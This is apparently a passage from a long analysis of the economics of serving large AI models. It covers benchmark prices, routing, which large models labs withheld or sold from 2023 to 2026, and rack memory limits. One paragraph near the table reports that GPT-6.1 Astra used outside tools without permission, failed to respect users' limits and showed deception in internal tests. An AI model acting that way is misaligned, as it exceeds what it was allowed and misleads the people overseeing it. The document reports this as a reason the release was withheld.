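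The gap between the two models also depends on the task. On CursorBench, a programming test, Fable 5.2 scored 60 per cent and Opus 5.5 scored 58. Opus led on ProgramBench, by 91.2 per cent to 85.6, and Fable led on Terminal-Bench-Science, by 74.6 per cent to 58.7. A customer with ordinary programming work might gain little from Fable, while a scientist could gain a lot. The scores come from Anthropic's own model card and announcement, and they don't include the cost of each run.

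Whether a larger model saves money can depend on its effort setting. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, compares their scores with the cost of running its tests. According to thezvi, Fable 5.2 scored 62 on the company's index at high effort and 65 at maximum. Both settings were on the cost-score frontier, meaning that no other tested option scored as well for less money. Maximum effort must therefore cost more than high effort, or the high setting would not be on the frontier. Fable also scored 51.4 per cent on AutomationBench, up from 42.5 for the best earlier Claude model, and thezvi attributes most of that gain to higher spending.

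Larger models can also become cheaper without being replaced by smaller ones. Anthropic claims that Opus 5.5 costs about 40 per cent less per task than Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 costs about 25 per cent less than Fable 5 on typical workloads. It attributes both reductions to lower prices and better efficiency, and says it preserved its margins. If so, its own costs per task fell too.

### How quickly a given ability gets cheaper

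A large model can charge more only for work that cheaper models do badly, and cheaper models keep improving. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how quickly the price of a fixed level of performance falls. They collected the lowest available token prices from April 2024 to October 2025, and multiplied them by the number of tokens that each model used to complete a benchmark. They then fitted this equation:

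log(price of running the benchmark) = b₀ + b₁ × log(s ÷ (1 − s)) + b₂ × time

Here s is the model's score as a fraction, and b₂ shows how the price changes over time for models with the same score. The main estimate excludes every model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one. Prices fell by a factor of about five to ten per year on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and on a set of competition mathematics problems.

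An earlier study by Cottier and colleagues found that the price per token for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 10 to 1,000 per year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute part of the difference to reasoning models, which may cost less per token but use many more tokens.

Better technology explains only some price cuts. To separate the causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models with published weights, which should sell at close to cost because any company can serve them. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they estimated that better algorithms reduced prices about threefold per year. Competition probably explains some of the rest, especially a sudden price drop among closed models with middling GPQA-Diamond scores.

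Prices fell fastest for the models with the highest GPQA-Diamond scores, dropping 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for those with the lowest. The researchers suggest that distillation or sparse designs may explain the difference, though they didn't test either.

The main estimate is that the price of a given ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year, or sevenfold in 10 to 15 months. That would cancel the smaller dense model's cost advantage over the larger one in the example. A developer that withdrew its largest model could expect to sell performance similar to that model's at the smaller model's price in about a year, if the trend continued and applied to its customers' work.

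There are good reasons to doubt that the saving applies to all of a lab's traffic. For SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, Gundlach and colleagues had only 21 data points, too few to rule out that there had been no progress. They also found that, ignoring scores, the cost of running benchmarks had stayed flat or risen over time because newer models were often larger and reasoned for longer. Many customers evidently spend the savings on better answers, which fits Dean's remark that people give better models harder work.

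### Routing

A developer can send easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a large model, a practice called routing. The customer can choose the model, or software can examine each request and choose. Anthropic recommends Haiku 5.5 for the simplest high-volume work, including routing itself, Sonnet 5.5 for everyday work with clear limits, and Fable 5.2 for the hardest technical projects.

Suppose a request takes one unit of accelerator time on the small model and seven on the large one. Serving 100 requests on the large model takes 700 units. If the developer sends 90 of them to the small model, the total falls by 77 per cent, to 160. The large model now handles a tenth of the requests but still uses 70 of the 160 units, or 44 per cent.

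Hard requests are often longer as well. If each of the ten needs three times as many tokens as an easy one, the large model uses 210 of 300 units. At $8 per million tokens, against $4 for the small model, it also brings in 40 per cent of the revenue from 10 per cent of the requests. A developer that seals the large model could therefore lose a large part of its business, even if the model handles a small share of traffic.

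If nobody can tell in advance which requests are hard, the developer can try the small model first and use the large one only when it fails:

average accelerator time = 1 + (1 − p) × 7

where p is the chance that the small model succeeds. This takes less time than always using the large model if p is above one in seven. At 60 per cent, the average is 3.8 units, a saving of 46 per cent. But the developer needs a cheap and reliable way to recognise failure. Automatic tests can often catch a broken program, while an error in a legal opinion may go unnoticed until it does harm. Customers whose first answer fails also have to wait for a second.

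Customers who choose for themselves may not pick the cheapest option. Thezvi finds that looking for the cheapest combination of model and effort level isn't worth the thought unless a job will use a great many tokens. He uses Opus 5.5 for most things and runs it at maximum effort for editing, unless he is in a hurry. A developer with enough accelerators can profit from habits like this, but one that is short of them has more reason to choose for the customer.

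Routing can also make the large model more expensive per token, because its batches get smaller. In the earlier example, shrinking the batch from 300 requests to 100 nearly tripled the larger dense model's cost per token. A developer running many copies of the model can avoid most of this increase by shutting some down and filling the rest, but a developer with only one copy can't.

Running fewer copies of the large model could make its weights somewhat safer, particularly if the developer removes them from rented sites and keeps them in one or two of its own buildings. Customers would notice little except perhaps a slightly longer delay. But those machines would still have to answer requests from the public, so routing alone doesn't seal the large model. To seal it, the developer would have to give up the hard requests or send them to a model derived from it, and those are the requests customers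 are most likely to pay extra for.

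## Which models labs have served since 2023

Anthropic's accounts combine all its models, but a developer's price list shows which ones it was willing to sell. If serving costs favour small models, developers should have moved towards them and withheld their largest models once demand took off in 2023. For about two years, they roughly did so. In 2026, however, Anthropic and OpenAI both began selling models at prices close to those of 2023, and at least one of these models was the largest its developer had yet offered.

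### How the models shrank

OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, had about 1.8 trillion. Erdil wrote in December 2024 that leading models would by then have had close to 10 trillion if that growth had continued. He estimated instead that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. The companies have published only the GPT-3 figure.

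Erdil estimated GPT-4o's size from its price and speed. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4 Turbo produced at most about 55 tokens per second for each user, while GPT-4o produced 100 to 150. Erdil then calculated how cost varies with speed for GPT-4 and for hypothetical smaller versions of it, running on NVIDIA H200 chips at $3 per hour each. He found that OpenAI would need a model about an eighth of GPT-4's size to comfortably exceed 100 tokens per second and still earn a margin at $10. He warned that this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which gives GPT-4o a range of roughly 100 to 400 billion parameters.

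A cruder calculation gives a similar answer. GPT-4o was 1.8 to 2.7 times as fast as GPT-4 Turbo. Erdil's square-root rule, which relates a model's size to its top speed, would give GPT-4o between a third and a seventh of GPT-4 Turbo's parameters. The estimate assumes that OpenAI ran both models near their top speed on similar hardware, which outsiders can't check.

The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is weaker. Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens and delivered about 60 tokens per second, and Erdil thought a very well optimised system might break even serving the full GPT-4 at that price and speed. He arrived at 400 billion parameters by assuming that Anthropic charged well above cost, and by noting that the model hardly slowed down when given 100,000 tokens of text. If Anthropic's margin was small, Sonnet could have been several times larger.

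Erdil also based his curves for GPT-4o on a shrunken GPT-4, but a sparser model could have had more weights at the same price. His estimates are therefore better evidence that tokens had become cheaper to produce than that there were fewer weights to steal. Models with published weights provide firmer evidence of shrinking. Two dense models, Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters) and Llama 3.3 70B, outperformed the original GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on benchmarks.

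Two of the four causes Erdil gave for the change concern serving. First, demand grew so fast after ChatGPT that overtraining and distillation became worthwhile. He thought it likely that OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were both distilled from larger models. Second, reasoning models, which may write ten tokens for each one the user sees, made fast and cheap tokens even more valuable.

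The other two causes concern training. Developers switched from a 2020 rule by Kaplan and colleagues to the Chinchilla rule, which calls for far fewer parameters per training token. They also began to use more computing power to generate good training data, which let them use larger training budgets without building larger models. The switch to the Chinchilla rule would have made models smaller even if serving had cost nothing, so serving costs don't explain all of the shrinking.

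### Claude 3.5 Opus, GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 Behemoth

During this period, three large models either never reached customers or didn't stay on sale for long.

When Anthropic released the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it promised a small version, Haiku, and a large one, Opus, later that year. It released Haiku in October but never released Opus, and it removed the promise from its website. Lee's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* (2024) compares two explanations, neither of which Anthropic confirmed. Bloomberg reported that Opus had fallen behind schedule and that leading developers were disappointed with their recent large training runs. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Opus had turned out well but Anthropic was using it to write training data for Sonnet and to judge Sonnet's answers during training.

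If SemiAnalysis was right, Anthropic used Claude 3.5 Opus as a teacher and never served it, although nobody reported that Anthropic had isolated it. Lee thought both explanations could be true. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a new Opus would have needed to be much better than Sonnet, its own student, to attract buyers. Lee argued that Anthropic would have sold a dramatically better model at whatever price covered its cost. OpenAI had just introduced a $200 monthly subscription, which suggested that some customers would pay for the best model.

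Lee made the same argument about Orion, the model OpenAI had intended as GPT-4's successor. The Information had reported that Orion was a much smaller improvement over earlier models than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3, and SemiAnalysis hinted that OpenAI was using it as a teacher. Two months later, OpenAI released Orion after all, under the name GPT-4.5. OpenAI described the model as very large and compute-intensive, and charged $150 per million output tokens, 15 times the price of GPT-4o.

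In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from its API in July because the new GPT-4.1 performed about as well or better on many tasks at much lower cost. UsagePricing (2026), an unofficial price tracker, lists GPT-4.1 at $8 per million output tokens. The removal is the best-documented case of a lab withdrawing a large model because of serving cost, since OpenAI gave the reason itself. OpenAI was still willing to try selling the model first.

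Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, while the model was still in training. Meta said Behemoth had nearly 2 trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active, and that it had distilled Llama 4 Maverick, a smaller model released the same day, from Behemoth. Anthropic has not confirmed that it used Claude 3.5 Opus as a teacher in this way.

Meta never released Behemoth. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had delayed it because engineers were struggling to improve it enough, but this reason came from an account of private doubts, not an official explanation. Meta probably didn't originally plan to protect the weights, because it published those of its other Llama 4 models.

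### Mythos and Fable

In spring 2026, a draft Anthropic announcement of a new model, Claude Mythos, leaked. WaveSpeed, an AI vendor, quotes the draft as calling Mythos "very expensive for us to serve" and very expensive for customers too. Anthropic had not approved the draft for publication, so it is weaker evidence than an official statement, but the prices that followed fit it well.

In April, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations that defend important software, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 12 founding participants, including Anthropic, and more than 40 other organisations with access. LLM Stats, a site that compares models, describes Mythos Preview as larger than any earlier Claude model, though Anthropic did not disclose a parameter count.

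Mythos Preview cost five times as much as Claude Opus 4.6, the Opus model of the time, which cost $5 and $25. However, Opus had recently become much cheaper. Mythos Preview cost only 67 per cent more than Opus 4.1, which had cost $15 and $75.

In June, Anthropic released two versions of a successor, both built on the same underlying model. Claude Mythos 5 went to vetted organisations, while Claude Fable 5, which had stricter safeguards, went on general sale. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists every Opus model from 4.5 to 5 at $5 and $25 at the end of August, so within two months the premium had fallen from five times the Opus price to twice.

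On 9 November, Anthropic cut the price again, to $8 and $40, when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (CIOL, 2026). That is 1.6 times the price of Opus 5. Opus 5.5 had replaced Opus 5 by then, and if it cost $4 and $20, the new models were still twice the price of the current Opus.

For some customers, the premium had already disappeared. Agents often send the same long text with every request, and Anthropic charges less for input it has already processed and cached. With Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic cut its price for reading cached text by 75 per cent, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*. The new price was $0.25 per million tokens, half the Opus 5 price. A request with 100,000 cached tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs 7.5 cents with either model, excluding any new input.

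These price cuts do not reveal how the models' sizes changed. Anthropic expected customers to find Mythos 5 comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, at less than half the price. Newer hardware, a lower profit margin, or a smaller model distilled from the preview could explain the lower price. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article about the June release, lists the parameter count and architecture of both versions as undisclosed. Anthropic certainly went back to selling a very large model in April, but with no published sizes, it is only likely that it was still selling one that large in November.

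Computing capacity limited sales at first. Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions for two weeks, then charge extra for it until the company had enough capacity. Goel reported in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that by November, Pro subscribers could use Fable for up to half of their weekly allowance. A developer that wanted to keep its large model away from most customers would have had little reason to offer them this access.

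On some tests, Fable 5.2 barely beats Opus 5.5, the model Anthropic recommends for most work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work done through a computer's command line, Thezvi gives scores of 67.6 per cent for Fable 5.2 and 66.4 per cent for Opus 5.5.

According to Goel, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models can also consult Fable on difficult problems, and Fable can hand simpler parts of a job back to them. Sealing Fable would end this, because the consultation happens while the customer's task is running.

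### Restricted customers, widespread machines

Restricting who can use Mythos does not confine its weights to a few machines. Anthropic offered even Mythos Preview through its own API and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to a notice on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. Goel adds that verified customers can use the fast mode of Mythos 5.2 on Google's cloud, in either an Anthropic-managed or a Google-managed version.

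The August price list also includes a 10 per cent surcharge for keeping Anthropic's processing in the United States, which applies to both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Requests from customers who do not pay it may presumably be processed in another country. So the strongest model that Anthropic sells, including the restricted version, probably runs in several companies' data centres and in more than one country. Selling to fewer customers may reduce the number of serving copies, but it does not by itself reduce the number of operators and sites.

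### Astra and its cheaper neighbour

OpenAI's prices rose more gradually. UsagePricing's list for March 2026 has GPT-5 at $10 per million output tokens, GPT-5.2 at $14 and GPT-5.4 at $15. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $20, according to MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI agents. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September at $50. That is five times what GPT-5 cost a year earlier and slightly less than the original GPT-4.

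Astra is probably a large model, but the public evidence is indirect. MindStudio reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips in Texas and called this its largest training run. But a developer can also spend a large training budget on a modestly sized model by giving it more text or more reinforcement learning. Astra's high price might reflect its size, its training cost, or how much customers would pay for the best model.

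OpenAI soon released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper alternative to Astra. *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* claims that it "nearly matches" Astra in programming, computer use and professional work and costs a fifth as much, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

OpenAI's own results put GPT-6.1 Sol level with Astra on DeepSWE, a programming test, and within 2.1 percentage points of it on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary software. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports these figures and notes that Astra still leads on scientific work. Thezvi reports that GPT-6.1 Sol scored 58.2 per cent on a public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 4.0, almost the same as the 57.9 per cent reported for Astra in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, although the two tests may have used different settings.

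This is encouraging for the sealing argument as far as ability goes, but the financial implications are mixed. A customer who moves from Astra to Sol and uses as many tokens as before pays OpenAI 80 per cent less, so OpenAI needs other buyers for the hardware this frees. OpenAI kept both models on sale, so it evidently still expects some customers to pay five times as much for Astra. Mint's *GPT-6.1 Sol vs GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as the flagship for the most demanding work and Sol as the lower-cost choice.

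Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has clearly said that it distilled its cheaper model from its larger one. OpenAI presents GPT-6.1 Sol as an upgrade to GPT-6 Sol, and it is unconfirmed whether Astra was used to train it. When Anthropic announced Fable 5, it discussed distillation only as something outsiders attempt. If its software flags someone as possibly collecting answers to train a rival model, Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable. Anthropic clearly believes that training on Fable's answers could improve another model a great deal, and nothing prevents it from training its own models on them. But Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol might also be good because their developers improved the data and training methods for all their models.

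### Reasons for holding models back

The table brings the main cases together. For the 2026 models, input tokens cost a fifth as much as output tokens.

| Model | Date | Price per million output tokens | Availability | Reason given for limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $60 | General | None |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | $75 | General | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | $15 | General | None |
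| GPT-4o, November version | November 2024 | $10 | General | None |
| Claude 3.5 Opus | Promised for 2024 | Never priced | Never released | None confirmed; reports cite weak results or use as a teacher |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | $150 | Preview; removed from the API in July 2025 | GPT-4.1 did about as well for less |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Announced April 2025 | Never priced | Never released | Still in training, according to Meta; too little improvement, according to press reports |
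| GPT-5 | August 2025 | $10 | General | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | $125 | Selected organisations | Ability to carry out cyberattacks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | $20 | Selected partners at first | Request from the US government |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | $50 | General, with limits for subscribers | Computing capacity |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | $50 | Vetted organisations | Cyber and biological abilities |
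| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $50 | In stages, then general | Refuses advanced cyber requests |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October 2026 | Never priced | Withheld | Failure to stay within users' limits |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Autumn 2026 | $10 | Paid plans and API | None |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | $40 | General | None |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | $40 | Vetted organisations | Cyber and biological abilities |

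Cost is the stated reason for only one withdrawal, that of GPT-4.5. It may also have influenced Anthropic's decision about Claude 3.5 Opus, because a slightly better model might be worth releasing if it cost a little more to run, but not if it cost five times as much. Reports that a model was "not good enough" and that it was "too expensive" may therefore describe the same decision.

Cost and safety were both reasons to restrict access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic said it was withholding the model until its safeguards were strong enough to prevent misuse, while the leaked draft cited the expense. A developer short of chips might well prefer to talk about safety in public. Still, expense alone is a poor explanation for limiting access to selected software defenders, because Anthropic could have sold the model to anyone at $125 per million output tokens and capped total use.

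The later pairs of models better separate cost from safety as reasons for restricting access. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model at the same price, so a token should cost Anthropic about the same to produce in either version. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to everybody and Mythos 5 only to organisations it has vetted, and safety must account for that difference. Anthropic kept the model in service by adding software that detects dangerous requests and passes them to Opus 4.8. In early use, more than 95 per cent of sessions never triggered this software, so Anthropic could still sell most of the large model's value.

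OpenAI went further and cancelled the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had become better at complex tasks but worse at respecting users' limits. Digital Trends reported that it sometimes turned to outside tools without permission and that OpenAI also found problems with deception. OpenAI kept the earlier GPT-6 Astra on sale and released GPT-6.1 Sol. Cost is an unlikely reason for the cancellation, since GPT-6 Astra is in the same expensive tier.

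OpenAI was worried about what the model might do, not about who might steal it, and it has not described the model as a teacher or said that it keeps the weights on isolated machines. To customers, though, the arrangement looks much like a sealed teacher, because the public gets a weaker model than the one the developer has.

Governments can also delay a release. OpenAI said it began GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the US government's request and planned a general release within weeks (quoted in Willison, 2026). The preview restriction also covered Terra and Luna, two cheaper models in the same family, so model size can't explain the restriction.

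No developer in these cases gave weight theft as its reason. The closest example is Anthropic's effort to stop outsiders from distilling Fable through its API. Distillation is copying without access to the weights, and Anthropic responded by filtering requests while continuing to sell the model.

### Erdil's forecast

In the same 2024 essay, Erdil predicted that models would stop shrinking. He argued that the switch to the Chinchilla rule could happen only once, and that demand was unlikely to jump again as sharply as it had after GPT-4. He also argued that better hardware would make larger models worth serving. He gave an 80 per cent chance that most models of the next generation, which he expected in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4.

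Nobody outside the companies can settle that forecast, because the companies haven't published the sizes of the models he had in mind, GPT-5 and Claude 4. GPT-5's price is slight evidence against the forecast. It was $10 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-4o's, which by the reasoning in his essay suggests a similar size, although cheaper hardware and sparser designs could have kept the price the same even if GPT-5 was much larger. GPT-4.5 was released within the period he forecast and may well have been larger than GPT-4, but OpenAI offered it in the API for less than five months.

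Erdil's broader prediction, that large models would return, has held up better. By Meta's account, Behemoth was slightly larger than Erdil's figure for GPT-4, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 is about one and a half times as large. Large models returned later than he expected, though, if only those that stayed on sale count.

Erdil also gave a 60 per cent chance that the largest models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after the next generation appeared, a period that runs into 2028. He estimated that 2024 hardware could serve a 100-trillion-parameter model for about $3,000 per million output tokens, at 10 to 20 tokens per second. He guessed that most customers would do better with a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that reasoned for longer. The most expensive model in the table, GPT-4.5, cost $150 per million output tokens, so nobody has yet tested demand at a price near $3,000.

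Whether models have grown since his essay also depends on whether one counts total parameters or those used per token. The dense Llama 3.1 405B was among the largest models with published weights in 2024. Kimi K3 stores about seven times as many parameters but uses a quarter as many per token.

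## Whether racks with more memory make very large models cheap to serve

In 2024, developers typically served models of GPT-4o's generation on eight-chip servers with about a terabyte of fast memory or less. By 2026, they could use racks that join 72 chips and hold 13 to 31 terabytes. If these racks make even the largest models cheap to serve, developers have less commercial reason to replace those models with derivatives, which weakens the first premise of the case for sealing.

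### What a larger scale-up system changes

A scale-up system is a group of accelerators linked fast enough to work as one machine. Data moves much more slowly between systems than within one. NVIDIA lists 216 terabytes per second for the links among the 72 chips in Vera Rubin, its newest rack, and 32.4 for the network connections leading out of it.

The dense 4-trillion-parameter model from the earlier example needed eight H100 servers, and its chips spent 24 milliseconds of every step waiting for one another. One rack of NVIDIA's GB200 chips can hold the whole model. If an exchange within the rack takes no longer than one within an H100 server, the wait falls to about 11 milliseconds. The time to read the weights also drops, from 19 milliseconds to 7. A customer served alone would then get about 56 tokens per second instead of 24.

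The GB200 rack can also serve many more requests at once. After loading the model's 4,000 GB of weights, the eight servers have 1,120 GB left for KV caches, enough for 320 requests. The rack has about 9,400 GB left, enough for nearly 2,700.

The table compares the H100 server with the racks that followed it. The last column divides each system's memory by its bandwidth, which gives the time needed to read the full memory once. A system whose memory is full of weights and caches has to read nearly all of it in every step, so this time largely determines how fast each customer gets an answer.

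| System | Chips | Fast memory | Memory bandwidth | Links between chips | Time to read all memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 0.64 TB | 27 TB/s | 7 TB/s | 24 ms |
| GB200 rack | 72 | 13.4 TB | 576 TB/s | 130 TB/s | 23 ms |
| GB300 rack | 72 | 20 TB | 576 TB/s | 130 TB/s | 35 ms |
| Vera Rubin rack | 72 | 20.7 TB | 1,400 TB/s | 216 TB/s | 15 ms |
| AMD Helios rack | 72 | 31 TB | 1,670 TB/s | 260 TB/s | 19 ms |
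| Rubin Ultra rack, as first announced | 144 | 150 TB | 4,600 TB/s | 1,500 TB/s | 33 ms |

The figures for NVIDIA's current racks come from NVIDIA itself. Those for AMD's Helios rack come from Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect*. The Rubin Ultra figures come from the hardware site Wccftech, with an obvious error in the units corrected. NVIDIA has reportedly changed the Rubin Ultra design since.

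NVIDIA's GB300 rack has 50% more memory than its GB200 rack but the same memory bandwidth, so reading the GB300's full memory takes 50% longer.

Published specifications can also change. In September 2026, NVIDIA lowered Vera Rubin's listed memory bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second per chip, and its link bandwidth from 3.6 to 3, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026). NVIDIA gave no explanation. But in February, Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) had reported in *Vera Rubin*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that memory suppliers were struggling to reach 22 terabytes per second and that early shipments would probably be closer to 20.

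Google and Amazon build large scale-up systems around their own chips. Chu and colleagues note that Google's TPU worked at rack scale even before GB200, and count Amazon's Trainium 3 among NVIDIA's competitors. SemiAnalysis reports that a message between chips takes several times longer on NVIDIA's Blackwell racks (GB200 and GB300) than on Google's or Amazon's systems. Nesov expects Google's hardware to keep an advantage until 2028 for models with tens of trillions of parameters. Anthropic, which uses Google's chips, may therefore have been able to serve very large models cheaply sooner than a company that relied on NVIDIA.

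### The largest model that a chain of racks can serve

Nesov also calculated how large a model can get before it becomes too slow to serve, starting with the time it takes to read a rack's memory. Each stack of memory chips (HBM) next to a GB200 chip holds 24 GB and delivers about 1 terabyte per second, so reading one stack takes about 24 milliseconds. The chips read all their stacks at once, so reading the whole rack takes the same time.

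He then set a speed of 80 tokens per second for each customer. He assumed that speculative decoding produces three tokens in each pass through the model, so one pass can take at most 3/80 of a second, or 37.5 milliseconds.

A model too big for one rack needs several, joined by pipelining. Nesov assumed that weights fill half of every rack's memory and KV caches fill the other half. At each rack that a request visits, the chips read all the weights stored there, but only the caches of the requests they are processing at that moment. In a chain of N racks, that is one Nth of the caches. If reading a full rack takes t milliseconds, then

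time at each rack = t ÷ 2 + t ÷ (2 × N)

time for the whole chain = t × (N + 1) ÷ 2

To keep a pass under 37.5 milliseconds, the developer has to keep N + 1 less than 75 ÷ t. For GB200, 75 ÷ 24 is about 3.1, so the developer can chain two racks, and a pass takes 36 milliseconds.

The largest model is the one whose weights fill half the memory of all the racks in the chain:

largest model = N × memory per rack ÷ 2 ÷ bytes per weight

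Nesov assumed that each weight takes 4 bits, or half a byte. With weights limited to half the memory, the two halves cancel, so the limit in trillions of parameters equals the number of racks times one rack's memory in terabytes. Two GB200 racks, which he puts at just under 14 terabytes each, can therefore serve a model of about 27 trillion parameters.

The same steps give limits of 1.3 trillion parameters for a pair of H100 servers, 20 trillion for a single GB300 rack and 83 trillion for four Vera Rubin racks. GB300's limit is lower than GB200's because, by Nesov's figures, its memory takes 36 milliseconds to read, which is too long to add a second rack to the chain. If customers accepted 50 tokens per second instead of 80, the developer could use two GB300 racks and serve a model with 40 trillion parameters.

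Nesov used the older, higher bandwidth for Vera Rubin. At the current 19.2 terabytes per second, reading a full chip's memory takes 15 milliseconds, and four racks take exactly 37.5 milliseconds. The limit of 83 trillion still holds, but with no margin. Using one rack fewer would lower it to 62 trillion.

These limits fit recent history fairly well. By Nesov's estimate, the best use of a 2024 training budget was a model with about 4.2 trillion parameters, but the servers of the time could handle little more than 1 trillion at this speed. This is another reason models shrank after GPT-4. He thought GPT-4.5 might have had about 7 trillion parameters. On the eight-chip B200 servers that may have been available at its release, a model that size would have needed five of them in a chain and produced at most 44 tokens per second. GB200 racks could have served it much better, but OpenAI removed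 it from the API within months.

### How much the extra weights add to the cost

A model can meet Nesov's speed target and still be expensive, because its weights leave less room for caches and, in a chain, the chips must read them again for each group of requests. The earlier formula for a single system extends to a chain of N racks:

cost relative to a model with negligible weights = 1 + N × W ÷ (N × H − W)

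W is the size of all the weights and H is the memory of one rack. The earlier assumptions still apply, including that there are enough customers to fill the memory. The results for single racks at 4 bits per weight follow.

| Total parameters | Size of weights | One GB200 rack | One Vera Rubin rack | One Helios rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 0.5 TB | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 4 trillion | 2 TB | 1.18 | 1.11 | 1.07 |
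| 10 trillion | 5 TB | 1.60 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| 20 trillion | 10 TB | 3.94 | 1.93 | 1.48 |
| 30 trillion | 15 TB | does not fit | 3.63 | 1.94 |

On a Vera Rubin rack, storing 4 trillion parameters adds only 11 per cent to the cost of a token, and storing 10 trillion adds about a third. This supports Nesov's claim that total size hardly affects cost on a big enough system. But the cost rises steeply once the weights take up most of the rack's memory.

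At the largest size that Nesov's speed target allows, weights fill half the memory and the formula reduces to N + 1. A 27-trillion-parameter model on two GB200 racks therefore costs three times as much per token as one with negligible weights, and an 83-trillion-parameter model on four Vera Rubin racks costs five times as much. A developer can thus serve much larger models at a good speed than it can serve cheaply.

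A developer can reduce the cost of storing a model by using fewer bits per weight. Vera Rubin's chips support a new format that stores each weight as a 3-bit code for one of eight values in a small table, which is shared by a block of 512 weights. In another SemiAnalysis article, *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) calculate that this would shrink Kimi K3 from about 1,490 GB to 1,090 GB. They caution that the effect on accuracy depends on how well the developer chooses the values in the tables.

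More memory does not reduce the arithmetic, which grows in proportion to the number of active parameters. Models with more total parameters usually have more active ones too, so the table shows only part of the difference between a large model and its derivative.

### What tests of Vera Rubin found

In July 2026, CoreWeave, which rents out accelerators, published early results from a Vera Rubin rack. Ibarra and colleagues compared them with SemiAnalysis's measurements of GB200 and GB300. Their headline finding was that Vera Rubin gives five times GB200's performance per dollar on DeepSeek R1, a sparse model with 671 billion parameters.

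The detailed comparison shows a smaller advantage at ordinary speeds. Vera Rubin's tokens were about 1.5 times cheaper than those from GB200 with July 2026 software at up to 100 tokens per second for each user, and 3 times cheaper at 200 to 250. The fivefold advantage is over GB300 at 300 tokens per second, a speed that GB300 can barely reach and GB200 can't reach at all.

NVIDIA says Vera Rubin delivers "one-tenth the cost per million tokens" of GB200 for highly interactive work with AI agents. The test behind this claim used Kimi-K2-Thinking, a version of the 1-trillion-parameter Kimi K2, with prompts of about 32,000 tokens and answers of about 8,000. NVIDIA says the results may change.

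The choice of comparison can account for much of the gap between the two. In CoreWeave's results, Vera Rubin was a little over twice as cheap as GB200 with its 2025 software at low speeds, and nearly eight times as cheap at 150 tokens per second. GB200's owners had since made it more efficient with better software, and Vera Rubin's will probably do the same. NVIDIA projected that GB200 would run trillion-parameter models 30 times faster than H100 servers, but it was comparing one rack with separate servers joined by a slower network, the arrangement that suits large models least.

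The specifications also suggest a gain of about 1.5 at ordinary speeds. Ibarra and colleagues put the cost of owning and running a chip at $3.57 per hour for Vera Rubin and $1.84 for GB200, a ratio of 1.9. The Vera Rubin rack has 2.4 times the memory bandwidth of the GB200 rack and, according to Chu and colleagues, about 3.5 times the low-precision arithmetic. Each dollar therefore buys about 1.25 times the bandwidth and 1.8 times the arithmetic.

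CoreWeave's figures warrant caution because SemiAnalysis didn't verify them and CoreWeave used a pre-production rack. Each test also consisted of one prompt of about 8,000 tokens and one answer of about 1,000, much less text than a programming agent handles.

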